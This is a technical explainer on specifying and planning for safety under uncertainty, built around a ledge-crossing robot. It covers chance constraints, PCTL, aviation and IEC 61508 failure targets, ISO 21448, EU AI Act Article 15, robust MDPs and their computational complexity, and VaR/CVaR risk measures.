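Suppose that the requirement is "at most a 5% chance of a fall per crossing". With a slip chance of p per step, the probability of at least one slip in four steps is

1 − (1 − p)^4.

At p = 1%, this is 3.94%, so the constraint allows the ledge. At p = 2%, it is 7.76%, so the robot must take the detour. The limit is p = 1.27%.

The ledge has the lower expected cost up to a slip chance of 1.6%, but it violates the constraint above 1.27%. At a slip chance of 1.5%, for example, the ledge has an expected cost of 9.63, compared with 10 for the detour, and a 5.87% chance of a fall. A robot that minimises expected cost would take the ledge and violate the constraint. Taking the detour to satisfy the constraint raises the expected cost by 0.37 per crossing but leads to fewer falls.

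A chance constraint also has to state the period it covers. With a 1% chance of slipping at each step, each crossing meets the 5% limit, but the chance of at least one fall in twenty crossings is 55%. If the 5% limit applied to all twenty crossings together, the chance of slipping could be no higher than 0.064% per step, or about one slip in 1,560 steps. Without a stated period, "at most a 5% chance of a fall" could mean a limit on each crossing or a limit on all twenty together, which is twenty times as strict.

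Randomised policies can also meet the constraint while sometimes choosing an action that exceeds its limit. At a slip chance of 1.5%, a robot could take the ledge on 85% of its trips, chosen at random, and the detour on the rest. Its overall chance of a fall would then be just under 5% per trip, and its expected cost would be about 9.69, lower than the detour's. This policy meets the constraint if the chance of a fall is calculated before the random draw, but each time the draw selects the ledge, the robot starts a crossing with a 5.87% chance of a fall. A designer who finds that unacceptable must apply the limit to every choice the policy can make.

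The constraint does not depend on how bad a fall is. If the penalty for a fall rose from 100 to 1,000, the ledge, with its 1% chance of a slip, would still satisfy the constraint. Whoever sets the limit has to account for severity beforehand by choosing a lower percentage for a worse event.

### Requirements as logical formulas

A sentence such as "the robot should rarely fall" is too loose for a computer to check. Temporal logic adds precise symbols for time to ordinary logic: F for "at some point from now on", G for "at every point from now on" and U for "until". Probabilistic computation tree logic, often shortened to PCTL, adds a limit on probability. In this notation, the 5% requirement is

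P≤0.05 [ F fallen ].

The formula means that the probability of ever entering the state "fallen" is at most 0.05. A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates whether the formula is true for a given MDP. For the ledge, it can work backwards from the last step, as in the calculation of expected cost. The chance of a fall is 1% with one step left, 1.99% with two, 2.97% with three and 3.94% at the start, which is below the 5% limit.

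An MDP doesn't specify which actions the robot takes, so the calculation also depends on the robot's policy. In the usual reading of PCTL, a formula is true of an MDP only if it holds for every possible policy. At a 2% slip chance, the formula here is false because one policy takes the ledge. Many model checkers can also search for a policy that satisfies the formula, and here they would return the one that takes the detour.

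Writing the requirement out exposes an omission. A robot that never leaves the start satisfies P≤0.05 [ F fallen ] perfectly. A better formula is

P≥0.95 [ ¬fallen U far side ],

where ¬ means "not". It means that, with a probability of at least 95%, the robot reaches the far side and does not fall before then. The ledge satisfies it at a 1% slip chance (96.06%), the detour satisfies it, and standing still does not.

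Formulas can also contain one another. The softened demand for a way back to safety becomes

P≥1 [ G ( P≥0.99 [ F≤10 safe ] ) ],

which means that the robot, with probability 1, only ever enters states from which it has at least a 99% chance of reaching a safe state within ten steps. If "safe" means standing on firm ground, the ledge fails this test at the state "fallen". A common extension of the logic covers limits on expected cost in the same way.

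The result of such a check holds only for the model. Dalrymple and colleagues state this in their proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The guarantee can cover a set of world models, as in the fourth form in the table. On the ledge, the chance of a fall rises with the chance of a slip, so a checker needs to test only the highest slip chance in the set.

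Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. If every model omits some outcomes, no developer can be sure that they have met this requirement. The formula defines the property and the degree exactly, but its range is limited to the outcomes the model includes.

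### Numerical targets in aviation and functional safety

Aviation has some of the strictest numerical requirements. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For large aircraft, the permitted frequency falls as severity rises, so the rules resemble a risk curve with three points. The usual limits are about one failure per 100,000 flight hours for failures with major effects, one per ten million for hazardous failures and one per billion for catastrophic ones.

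Such a target is clear, but confirming it by flying the aircraft would take far too long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from those of the parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, if each of two redundant parts fails at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two parts that each fail once in 30,000 hours would therefore come close to the one-in-a-billion target. Independence is hard to achieve with AI components. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so a second copy of a language model adds much less protection than the formula implies.

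IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which covers electronic systems that have to act correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a device that acts occasionally, each level sets a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure when the device has to act. For a device that acts often or continuously, each level sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

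| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for SIL 4 as a probability below 10^-5. This is stricter than the standard, where 10^-5 is the bottom of the SIL 4 range for rare use. The figures apply to the protective function, not the whole machine. If a rope brake has to catch the robot after a slip, each slip is a "demand", and the relevant probability is that the brake fails to catch the robot. Comparing these figures directly with the 3.94% chance of a slip would be a mistake.

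A manufacturer can calculate the failure probability of a brake or a relay from data on its parts. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so for software the standard mainly prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter with each level. Those methods assume that engineers understand how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a learned system's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They recommend surrounding the learned component with simpler "guards" that engineers can analyse by conventional methods. The numerical target then applies mainly to the guard. This works for a brake that responds to a sudden drop, but less well for a guard that has to recognise wet rock before the robot steps on it, because that guard probably needs machine learning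 too.

### Hazards without a malfunction

A robot can slip on wet rock and fall even when its motors work as designed and its software has no bugs. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They arise when a function is inadequate for a situation, or when people misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably have foreseen. A typical case is a working camera that misses a pedestrian because the sun is low. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electronics.

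Of the rules described here, ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing unexpected outcomes, although it does not apply to a robot on a rock face. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the ledge example, rain would be a known hazardous scenario and the collapse would be an unknown one.

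The standard sets no universal figure for acceptable risk. Developers choose and justify their own criterion, so two careful developers could follow the same steps and arrive at different limits. They can check from its wording whether they have analysed the conditions that trigger hazards, set a criterion and gathered evidence on whether the system meets it. They can never confirm that the search for unknown scenarios is complete, because nobody knows how many remain.

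### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could significantly affect safety, fundamental rights or critical services. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

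The Act covers a broad range of disturbances, from a broken joint to wet rock, and so includes both fault tolerance and robustness in the narrower sense of Lussier and colleagues. The required degree of robustness is less clear, since neither "appropriate" nor "as resilient as possible" is a number. Recital 74, one of the recitals that explain the Act's articles, helps a little. As quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a set of guiding questions from 2026, it ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A developer could therefore compare a robot with the best similar robots, but could not tell whether a 3.94% chance of a fall is lawful. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that both the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions remain insufficiently specified.

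There is a case for leaving numbers out of the law, because the same Act covers software that sorts job applications and software that steers machines, and no single failure rate would suit both. Technical standards can supply the details for each field. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. The law presumes that a system which conforms to a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirements, so a standard on robustness would give developers more definite criteria to check their systems against.

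Until then, developers can use proposed checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into stress tests with extreme loads, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberately caused failures in realistic conditions. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A developer can answer that item with certainty, but the answer could be "yes" even if a robot fell in every test.

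Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the standards were late. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

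The same amendment removes machinery, including many robots, from the direct scope of Article 15. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a ledge-crossing robot that counts as machinery would therefore have to meet the requirements in that regulation, which have not been written yet.

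### Stricter requirements for more autonomous systems

Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect can catch many of its mistakes, but when an agent issues refunds by itself, every mistake reaches a customer. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a restricted trial to normal use. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average score.

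The proposal does not include specific thresholds, but we can calculate one. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine out of ten, then 1% of tasks end in harm. To reach the same 1% without a reviewer, the agent has to make harmful mistakes in only 1% of tasks. The calculation depends on the reviewer's real catch rate, and reviewers are likely to miss silent failures, whose results look normal. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, 5% of tasks end in harm, and the requirement on the agent should be almost as strict as if nobody reviewed its work.

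Harm also depends on more than autonomy. An unattended agent that sorts photographs can do less damage than one that deletes databases under a supervisor who is tired or approves commands in bulk. Requirements should therefore depend on autonomy, the severity of the harm and whether anyone can undo the action. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account, with a written procedure that lists permitted tools, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping and steps that need human confirmation. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent cannot waive them. A developer can check such a list item by item, for example by testing whether the agent can delete the database without confirmation, but cannot check "appropriate" robustness this way.

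## Planning when the probabilities may be wrong

A designer who does not trust a slip chance of 1% can give the planner a range instead, such as 0.5% to 2%, and have it find the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst slip chance in that range. This makes the model a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. Solving a robust MDP is the standard way to guarantee a limit on expected cost for every model in a set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) traces the idea to 1973. It became an active field of research in the mid-2000s, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

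### A game against nature

A robust MDP works like a game between the planner and an imaginary adversary called nature. In each state, the planner picks an action, and nature sees it and picks its transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. Chance then determines the next state using those probabilities. The planner tries to minimize the expected cost, while nature tries to maximize it. Nature can raise the chance of a slip from 1% to 2%, but it cannot make the robot slip. Unlike the adversaries in some training methods, it also cannot replace the robot's action with a different one.

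The robust Bellman equation gives the expected cost from each state if both sides play as well as they can:

V(s) = min_a max_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Σ P(s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + V(s′)].

V(s) is the worst-case expected cost from state s onwards, and it is zero in a stopping state. U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. Each P in that set gives a probability P(s′) for every next state s′, and c(s, a, s′) is the cost of moving there, so the sum over next states is an ordinary expected cost. The max is over nature's choice of P, and the min is over the planner's choice of action. If U(s, a) has only one member, the max has no effect, and the equation reduces to the one used in the backward calculation that gave 7.78.

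Because V appears on both sides, a planner solves the equation by repeated substitution, a method called robust value iteration:

1. Give every state an estimated cost, for example zero.
2. For each state and action, find the member of the uncertainty set with the highest expected cost, using the current estimates for the next states.
3. Replace each state's estimate with the lowest of these costs among its actions.
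4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, then choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost in each state.

In the ledge example, a slip carries a penalty of 100, the last safe step 4, the detour 10, and every other step 0. These penalties give the same totals as before. The uncertainty set for each step contains every slip probability from 0.5% to 2%.

| Round | Start | Foothold 1 | Foothold 2 | Foothold 3 |
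|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.92 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 7.80 | 5.92 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 9.65 | 7.80 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 9.65 | 7.80 | 5.92 |

At foothold 3, a slip costs 100 and a safe step costs 4, so the worst case is the highest slip chance, 0.02. This gives an expected cost of 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.92. The other states still estimate later costs as zero, so in round 1 they include only the risk of an immediate slip, 0.02 × 100 = 2. Each later round corrects the estimate one foothold further back. In round 4, the estimated cost of the ledge from the start reaches 11.45. The detour costs 10, so the planner takes it. A fifth round changes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

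If the upper limit is 1.5% instead of 2%, the worst case on the ledge is 9.63, and the planner takes the ledge. The lower limit of 0.5% and the robot's best estimate of 1% don't affect the decision in either case, because the worst case is always at the upper limit. The decision depends only on whether that limit is above the break-even point of 1.6%.

### Building the set from data

A robust planner is more cautious where it has less data. Suppose the robot slipped 10 times in its first 1,000 steps. A standard 95% confidence interval for the slip chance then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and a robust planner takes the detour. With 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the robust planner takes the ledge. An ordinary planner would take the ledge in both cases because the estimate is 1% each time.

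Grand-Clément notes that if the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the policy performs at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least 95% confidence. But the set has to contain all the true probabilities at once, which is harder to ensure in a large model. With 1,000 separate intervals, a simple way to get 95% confidence in all of them together is to construct each at 99.995%, which makes each one much wider than it would be at 95%.

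AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), by Badings and Jansen, describes a method for controlling a delivery drone in turbulent air. The method divides the continuous space of positions and velocities into regions, then uses a finite number of observations of the turbulence to compute lower and upper limits on the probability of moving between regions. In simulations, the drone took a short, narrow path between obstacles when turbulence was weak and a longer path around them when it was strong.

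When an action has more than two possible outcomes, the bad ones cannot always all reach their upper limits, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way to find the worst combination of probabilities. For example, a gripper might have a 0.5% to 2% chance of knocking over a cup, a 3% to 10% chance of missing it and a 90% to 96% chance of grasping it. The method starts with the lower limits, which add up to 93.5%, and assigns the remaining 6.5 points beginning with the worst outcome. The chance of knocking the cup over rises by 1.5 points to its limit of 2%. The other 5 points raise the chance of missing it to 8%, and the chance of grasping it stays at 90%.

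Other sets limit the total distance from an estimate. The L1 distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the differences between their probabilities, ignoring signs. If the estimate is a 1% chance of a slip and the permitted distance is 0.02, the chance of a slip can rise to 2%, because moving one percentage point from "holds" to "slips" changes both probabilities by 0.01. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) also covers Wasserstein sets, which take into account how far apart the outcomes are. In such a set, moving probability from a firm landing to a slightly crooked one can use up less of the permitted distance than moving the same amount to a fall.

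Most of these sets cannot cover an outcome that is missing from the model. Suilen and colleagues explain that the usual methods require "graph preservation", meaning that a transition with zero probability in one member of the set has zero probability in all of them. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) makes a similar "Constant-Support Assumption" for many of its results: the planner knows which states can follow an action and is unsure only of their probabilities. Some looser sets allow a positive probability for a state that the estimate had ruled out, but that state must already be in the model. Even a very wide range of slip probabilities therefore does not cover the collapse of the ledge.

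### Rectangularity

In the ledge calculation, nature chose a slip chance of 2% four times, and no choice restricted the next. This independence is called rectangularity. On a graph of the slip chance at one step against the slip chance at another, the permitted combinations fill a rectangle. A rule such as "at most one of the two can be 2%" would cut off its upper right corner.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because nature can make each choice separately. At any foothold, the worst-case chance of slipping depends only on the costs of the possible next states, so the planner can work through the model one state at a time. Without rectangularity, a choice at the first foothold may restrict the choices at the third, and the planner has to consider them together. Suilen and colleagues also report that, under rectangularity, the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness, and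 it makes no difference whether nature has to repeat its choice when the system returns to a state.

A weaker version requires independence between states but not between the actions available in one state. The worst-case probabilities are then fixed before the action is picked. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown probability, and a value that is bad for one action is good for the other. The planner can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if the worst case can depend on the action picked, but can guarantee 75 by picking an action at random if it can't. The best policy can be awkward to write down, however, because it may involve irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a case with two states and whole-number rewards in which the planner should choose one action with a probability of √3 − 1, or about 73.2%.

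Rectangularity makes plans more cautious. Suppose there is a single wet patch somewhere on the ledge, so one of the four steps has a 2% chance of a slip and the other three have 1%. Wherever the patch is, the robot crosses safely with a probability of 0.99³ × 0.98, or 95.09%. The worst case is then 8.71, which makes the ledge better than the detour. A rectangular set cannot restrict the higher slip chance to one step. It has to allow 2% at every step where the patch might be, which is all four, so the worst case rises to 11.45 and the robot takes the detour.

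### The cost of computing a robust plan

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the problem. In a polynomial-time method, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a certain large family. Many problems in that family have no known polynomial-time method.

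For general uncertainty sets, even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof builds a robust MDP from a network of points, one of which gives a reward. In the worst case, the transition probabilities keep the system away from that point for as long as possible. The delay can reach its theoretical maximum only if the network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Deciding whether such a round trip exists is a classic NP-hard problem, and a fast way to calculate the worst case would solve it.

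Planning is much easier with rectangular sets. Value iteration gets as close to the answer as the designer wants, and policy iteration can find it exactly. Policy iteration starts with any policy, calculates its worst-case costs, switches actions wherever that would lower them, and repeats until no switch helps. If it starts with a policy that takes the ledge, it calculates a worst-case cost of 11.45, switches to the detour, which has a cost of 10, and stops.

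The running time of such methods usually depends on a discount factor, a number below one that makes later outcomes count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a planner looks roughly a hundred steps ahead, and with 0.999 roughly a thousand. Several papers from 2026 treat this factor as fixed and examine whether a strongly polynomial algorithm exists. The limit on the number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm depends only on the size of the model, such as its numbers of states and actions, and not on how many digits the probabilities have. Changing the chance of a slip from 1% to 1.0037% makes individual multiplications take longer but does not raise this limit.

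Ye (2005, 2011) gave strongly polynomial algorithms for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. The first such algorithm for robust MDPs came in January 2026, when Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for rectangular uncertainty sets in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial-time result for such sets without proof. Its argument turns the problem into a game where nature has one move for each corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

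Results for other kinds of set followed within months. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) showed that policy iteration runs in polynomial time, though not necessarily strongly polynomial time, for every rectangular set with flat sides. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) added a strongly polynomial result for L1 distance. In October, Zhong and Ye extended such results to intervals of any width and to Wasserstein sets. They also wrote the problem as a single linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good software exists. Earlier attempts to extend the linear program for ordinary MDPs had produced either much harder problems or approximations.

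The shape of the set affects how hard it is to compute exact answers. If the designer measures distance in a straight line, as on a map, the set is round and its worst case can involve square roots. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues proved that checking whether such a worst case exceeds a given limit is at least as hard as checking whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can be extremely close, and they knew of no polynomial-time method for comparing them, despite work on the question since 1976. This hardly affects a robot designer, who can use value iteration and accept an error in the sixth decimal place.

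The problem also becomes harder if the discount factor may be arbitrarily close to one. Suilen and Pérez proved that a polynomial-time method for this case would also solve parity games, which are two-player games used in checking software. In October 2026, Zhong and Ye still described finding a polynomial-time method for parity games as an open problem. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), published the same month, gives a method only somewhat slower than polynomial for a broad class of equations. The robust Bellman equation belongs to this class when it uses discounting and a rectangular set, so the method can approximate robust plans even when the discount factor is very close to one. In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gave a polynomial-time method for related games with a fixed number of chance positions.

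In practice, robust planning is already fast enough for large models. Meggendorfer and colleagues solved robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute, partly because their program never constructs the full game against nature. But a robot can need a much larger model. If ten quantities describe its situation and each can take ten values, the model has ten billion states.

### Reducing excess caution

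With a range of 0.5% to 2%, the robust planner always takes the detour. If the true slip chance is 0.5%, the ledge would have cost only 5.91, so the detour wastes 4.09 per crossing. Taking the ledge when the slip chance is 2% would waste 1.45. The robust planner doesn't compare these losses, because it compares only the worst-case cost of each route.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that a rectangular set lets all the probabilities take their worst values at once, which rarely happens. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the wind does not depend on how a drone flies, so planning as if it did may be too conservative. These are good objections to wide rectangular sets, but not to planning for a set of models in general, because several methods keep the worst-case guarantee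 while restricting which combinations of probabilities are allowed.

Mannor and colleagues give nature a budget. The probabilities may depart from their estimates at most D times, and the planner keeps track of how many departures, d, nature has left. In terms of costs, their equation is

V(s, d) = min_a max { Q₀(s, a, d), max_{P ∈ U(s, a)} Q_P(s, a, d − 1) }.

Q₀ is the expected cost if the estimated probabilities hold at this step, which leaves the budget unchanged. Q_P is the expected cost if the probabilities are P instead, which leaves one fewer departure for later steps. When d is zero, only Q₀ remains. A planner can solve this by working backwards, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the budget. With estimates of 1% and departures of up to 2%, the worst case on the ledge is 8.71 for a budget of one, 9.64 for two and 10.55 for three. The robot therefore takes the ledge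 unless three or more steps can be wet.

The budget can be small even in a large model if departures are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 states has a 1% chance of differing from its estimate. On average, ten will differ, and a formula by Mannor and colleagues shows that, with at least 95% probability, no more than 18 will. A rectangular set would protect against all 1,000 differing. But if rain wets the whole ledge, all four steps change together. A planner with a budget of one would then calculate an expected cost of at most 8.71 and take the ledge, although the true expected cost is 11.45. A budget is safe only if the designer has good reason to think the errors have separate causes. Budgets on nature are also closely related to the conditional value at risk.

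The backward calculation also assumes that the planner notices each departure after it happens, as a helicopter pilot can see a storm in Mannor and colleagues' example. If the departures are fixed in advance and the planner cannot observe them, the problem is NP-hard even for very simple uncertainty sets. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the policy may use randomness. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that, for policies without randomness, the problem remains NP-hard even with two stages and a single reward that may change.

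A designer can also link the slip probabilities of different steps directly. Suppose a north wind raises the slip chance to 2% on the first two steps and lowers it to 0.5% on the last two, while a south wind does the opposite. The wind cannot blow from both directions at once, so the worst case is 8.72 and the robot takes the ledge. A rectangular set would again allow 2% on every step. Linking the steps does not help against rain, which is the worst weather for all of them.

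Links between probabilities also let a planner learn from what has happened. In an example by Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner does not know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, while one that remembers its first result can choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case reward is 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it, out of a possible 4.74. If the two actions could swap effects before every move, the first result would be useless.

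Planning with such sets is NP-hard in general, but Goyal and Grand-Clement found a tractable kind. They write the transition probabilities for every state and action as a weighted average of a few basic distributions, which might represent common causes such as the weather. The weights are known, and each basic distribution can vary independently of the others. Two states with the same weights for an action therefore always have the same transition probabilities for it. In two numerical examples, the resulting policies had higher rewards than policies planned with independent states, both in the worst case and under the estimated probabilities. The approach requires the designer to know which causes the states share and how strongly each cause affects them.

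Abate and colleagues leave the uncertainty set unchanged and compare policies that tie in the worst case. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every member of the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. In their example, two actions can lead to a rewarding state, one with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0 and both actions are worthless, so an ordinary robust planner may choose either. The action with probability 2ξ is better for every other value, so a best-effort policy always takes it. Abate and colleagues proved that a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort always exists when the transition probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states, and that finding one takes little more computation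 than robust value iteration.

This improvement leaves the worst case unchanged, but it applies only to ties. If the upper limit on the slip chance were exactly the break-even point of about 1.6%, the ledge and the detour would both have a worst case of 10. A best-effort policy would then take the ledge, which is better at every lower slip chance. With an upper limit of 2%, the worst case is 11.45 for the ledge and 10 for the detour, so there is no tie and the robot still takes the detour.

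## Planning for the worst share of outcomes

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that a robust planner accounts for errors in its model but is neutral to the risk from chance, because it still evaluates each policy by an average. Two routes with a worst-case expected cost of 10 rank equally, even if every trip on one costs 10, while on the other one trip in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing. This is reasonable for a policy that runs many times, but a designer who worries about single bad runs can have the planner minimise a measure of the high-cost tail of the cost distribution instead. The two most common measures come from finance.

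### Value at risk and CVaR

Let Z be the total cost of a run and α a share of runs, such as 10%. The value at risk (VaR) is

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }.

With α = 10%, the value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that at least 90% of runs stay within. On the ledge, with a 1% chance of a slip per step, 96.06% of crossings cost 4, so the VaR is 4. The detour has a VaR of 10, so a planner that minimises VaR takes the ledge. Like a chance constraint, VaR does not measure how bad outcomes get beyond the threshold. If a fall cost a million instead of 100, the VaR of the ledge would still be 4.

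The VaR of two independent risks combined can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Gagne and Dayan (2021) note in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that VaR fails to reward diversification. For example, at α = 5%, one crossing of the ledge has a VaR of 4. If two robots cross separately, the chance of at least one fall is 7.73%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 104, while their separate VaRs add up to 8.

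The formula for CVaR, the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, is

CVaR_α(Z) = min_w { w + (1/α) · E[max(Z − w, 0)] }.

The formula takes the average excess above a threshold w, divides it by α because only that share of runs counts, and adds the result to w. The total is smallest when w equals the VaR. For the worst tenth of crossings, w is 4 and the excess is 96 with probability 3.94%, which gives 4 + 10 × 0.0394 × 96 = 41.8.

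Counting crossings gives the same figure. Falls make up 3.94 percentage points of the worst tenth, and safe crossings make up the other 6.06, so the average is (3.94 × 100 + 6.06 × 4) / 10 = 41.8. The common shortcut of averaging all costs at or above the VaR fails here because the VaR is 4 and every crossing costs at least that much, so the shortcut returns the ordinary average of 7.78.

| Share of outcomes considered | VaR of the ledge | CVaR of the ledge | Either measure for the detour |
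|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 4 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 11.6 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 41.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 4 | 79.7 | 10 |
| 3% | 100 | 100 | 10 |

CVaR equals the expected cost when the share is 100%, and approaches the worst cost possible under the model as the share shrinks towards zero. A planner that minimises CVaR chooses the detour whenever the share is below about 63%. Limiting CVaR instead of minimising it can be more lenient. If the average cost of the worst tenth of trips must be at most 50, the ledge is acceptable as long as the chance of slipping is no more than 1.22% per step.

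CVaR is the average cost of the worst share of runs, so it doesn't depend on the other runs or on how costs vary within that share. At a share of 3%, the ledge scores 100 whether a safe crossing costs 4 or 40. At a larger share, the worst trips on the ledge include both falls and safe crossings, yet the ledge scores the same as a route on which every bad trip costs exactly 41.8. Several policies can therefore tie for the best CVaR but differ in average cost. Rigter developed an algorithm that picks the tied policy with the lowest average cost.

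### Caution about luck and caution about model error

CVaR takes the model's probabilities at face value, yet it also protects against some errors in them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, imagined an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities by factors of its choice. The new probabilities must still add up to one at each step, and the factors along any complete trajectory (one possible course of events) may multiply to at most η. For a given policy, they showed that

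CVaR_{1/η}(Z) = the highest expected cost that the adversary can cause.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so multiplying each transition probability by a factor multiplies the trajectory's probability by the product of the factors. The adversary is in effect giving each trajectory a weight between 0 and η. To do the most damage, it gives the full weight η to the highest-cost trajectories until the new probabilities add up to one. These trajectories make up a share 1/η of the original probability, and all others get a weight of zero. The expected cost is then the average over the worst 1/η of outcomes. In general, the adversary has to know the path so far as well as the current state to achieve these weights.

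With η = 10 on the ledge, the adversary multiplies the probability of every crossing that ends in a fall by ten. The chance of a fall rises from 3.94% to 39.4%, and the expected cost is 0.394 × 100 + 0.606 × 4 = 41.8, the same as the CVaR of the worst tenth. To do this, the adversary sets the chance of slipping to 10% on the first step, 11% on the second, 12.2% on the third and 13.8% on the last. The chance rises because each safe step has a factor below one, which leaves more of the budget for later steps.

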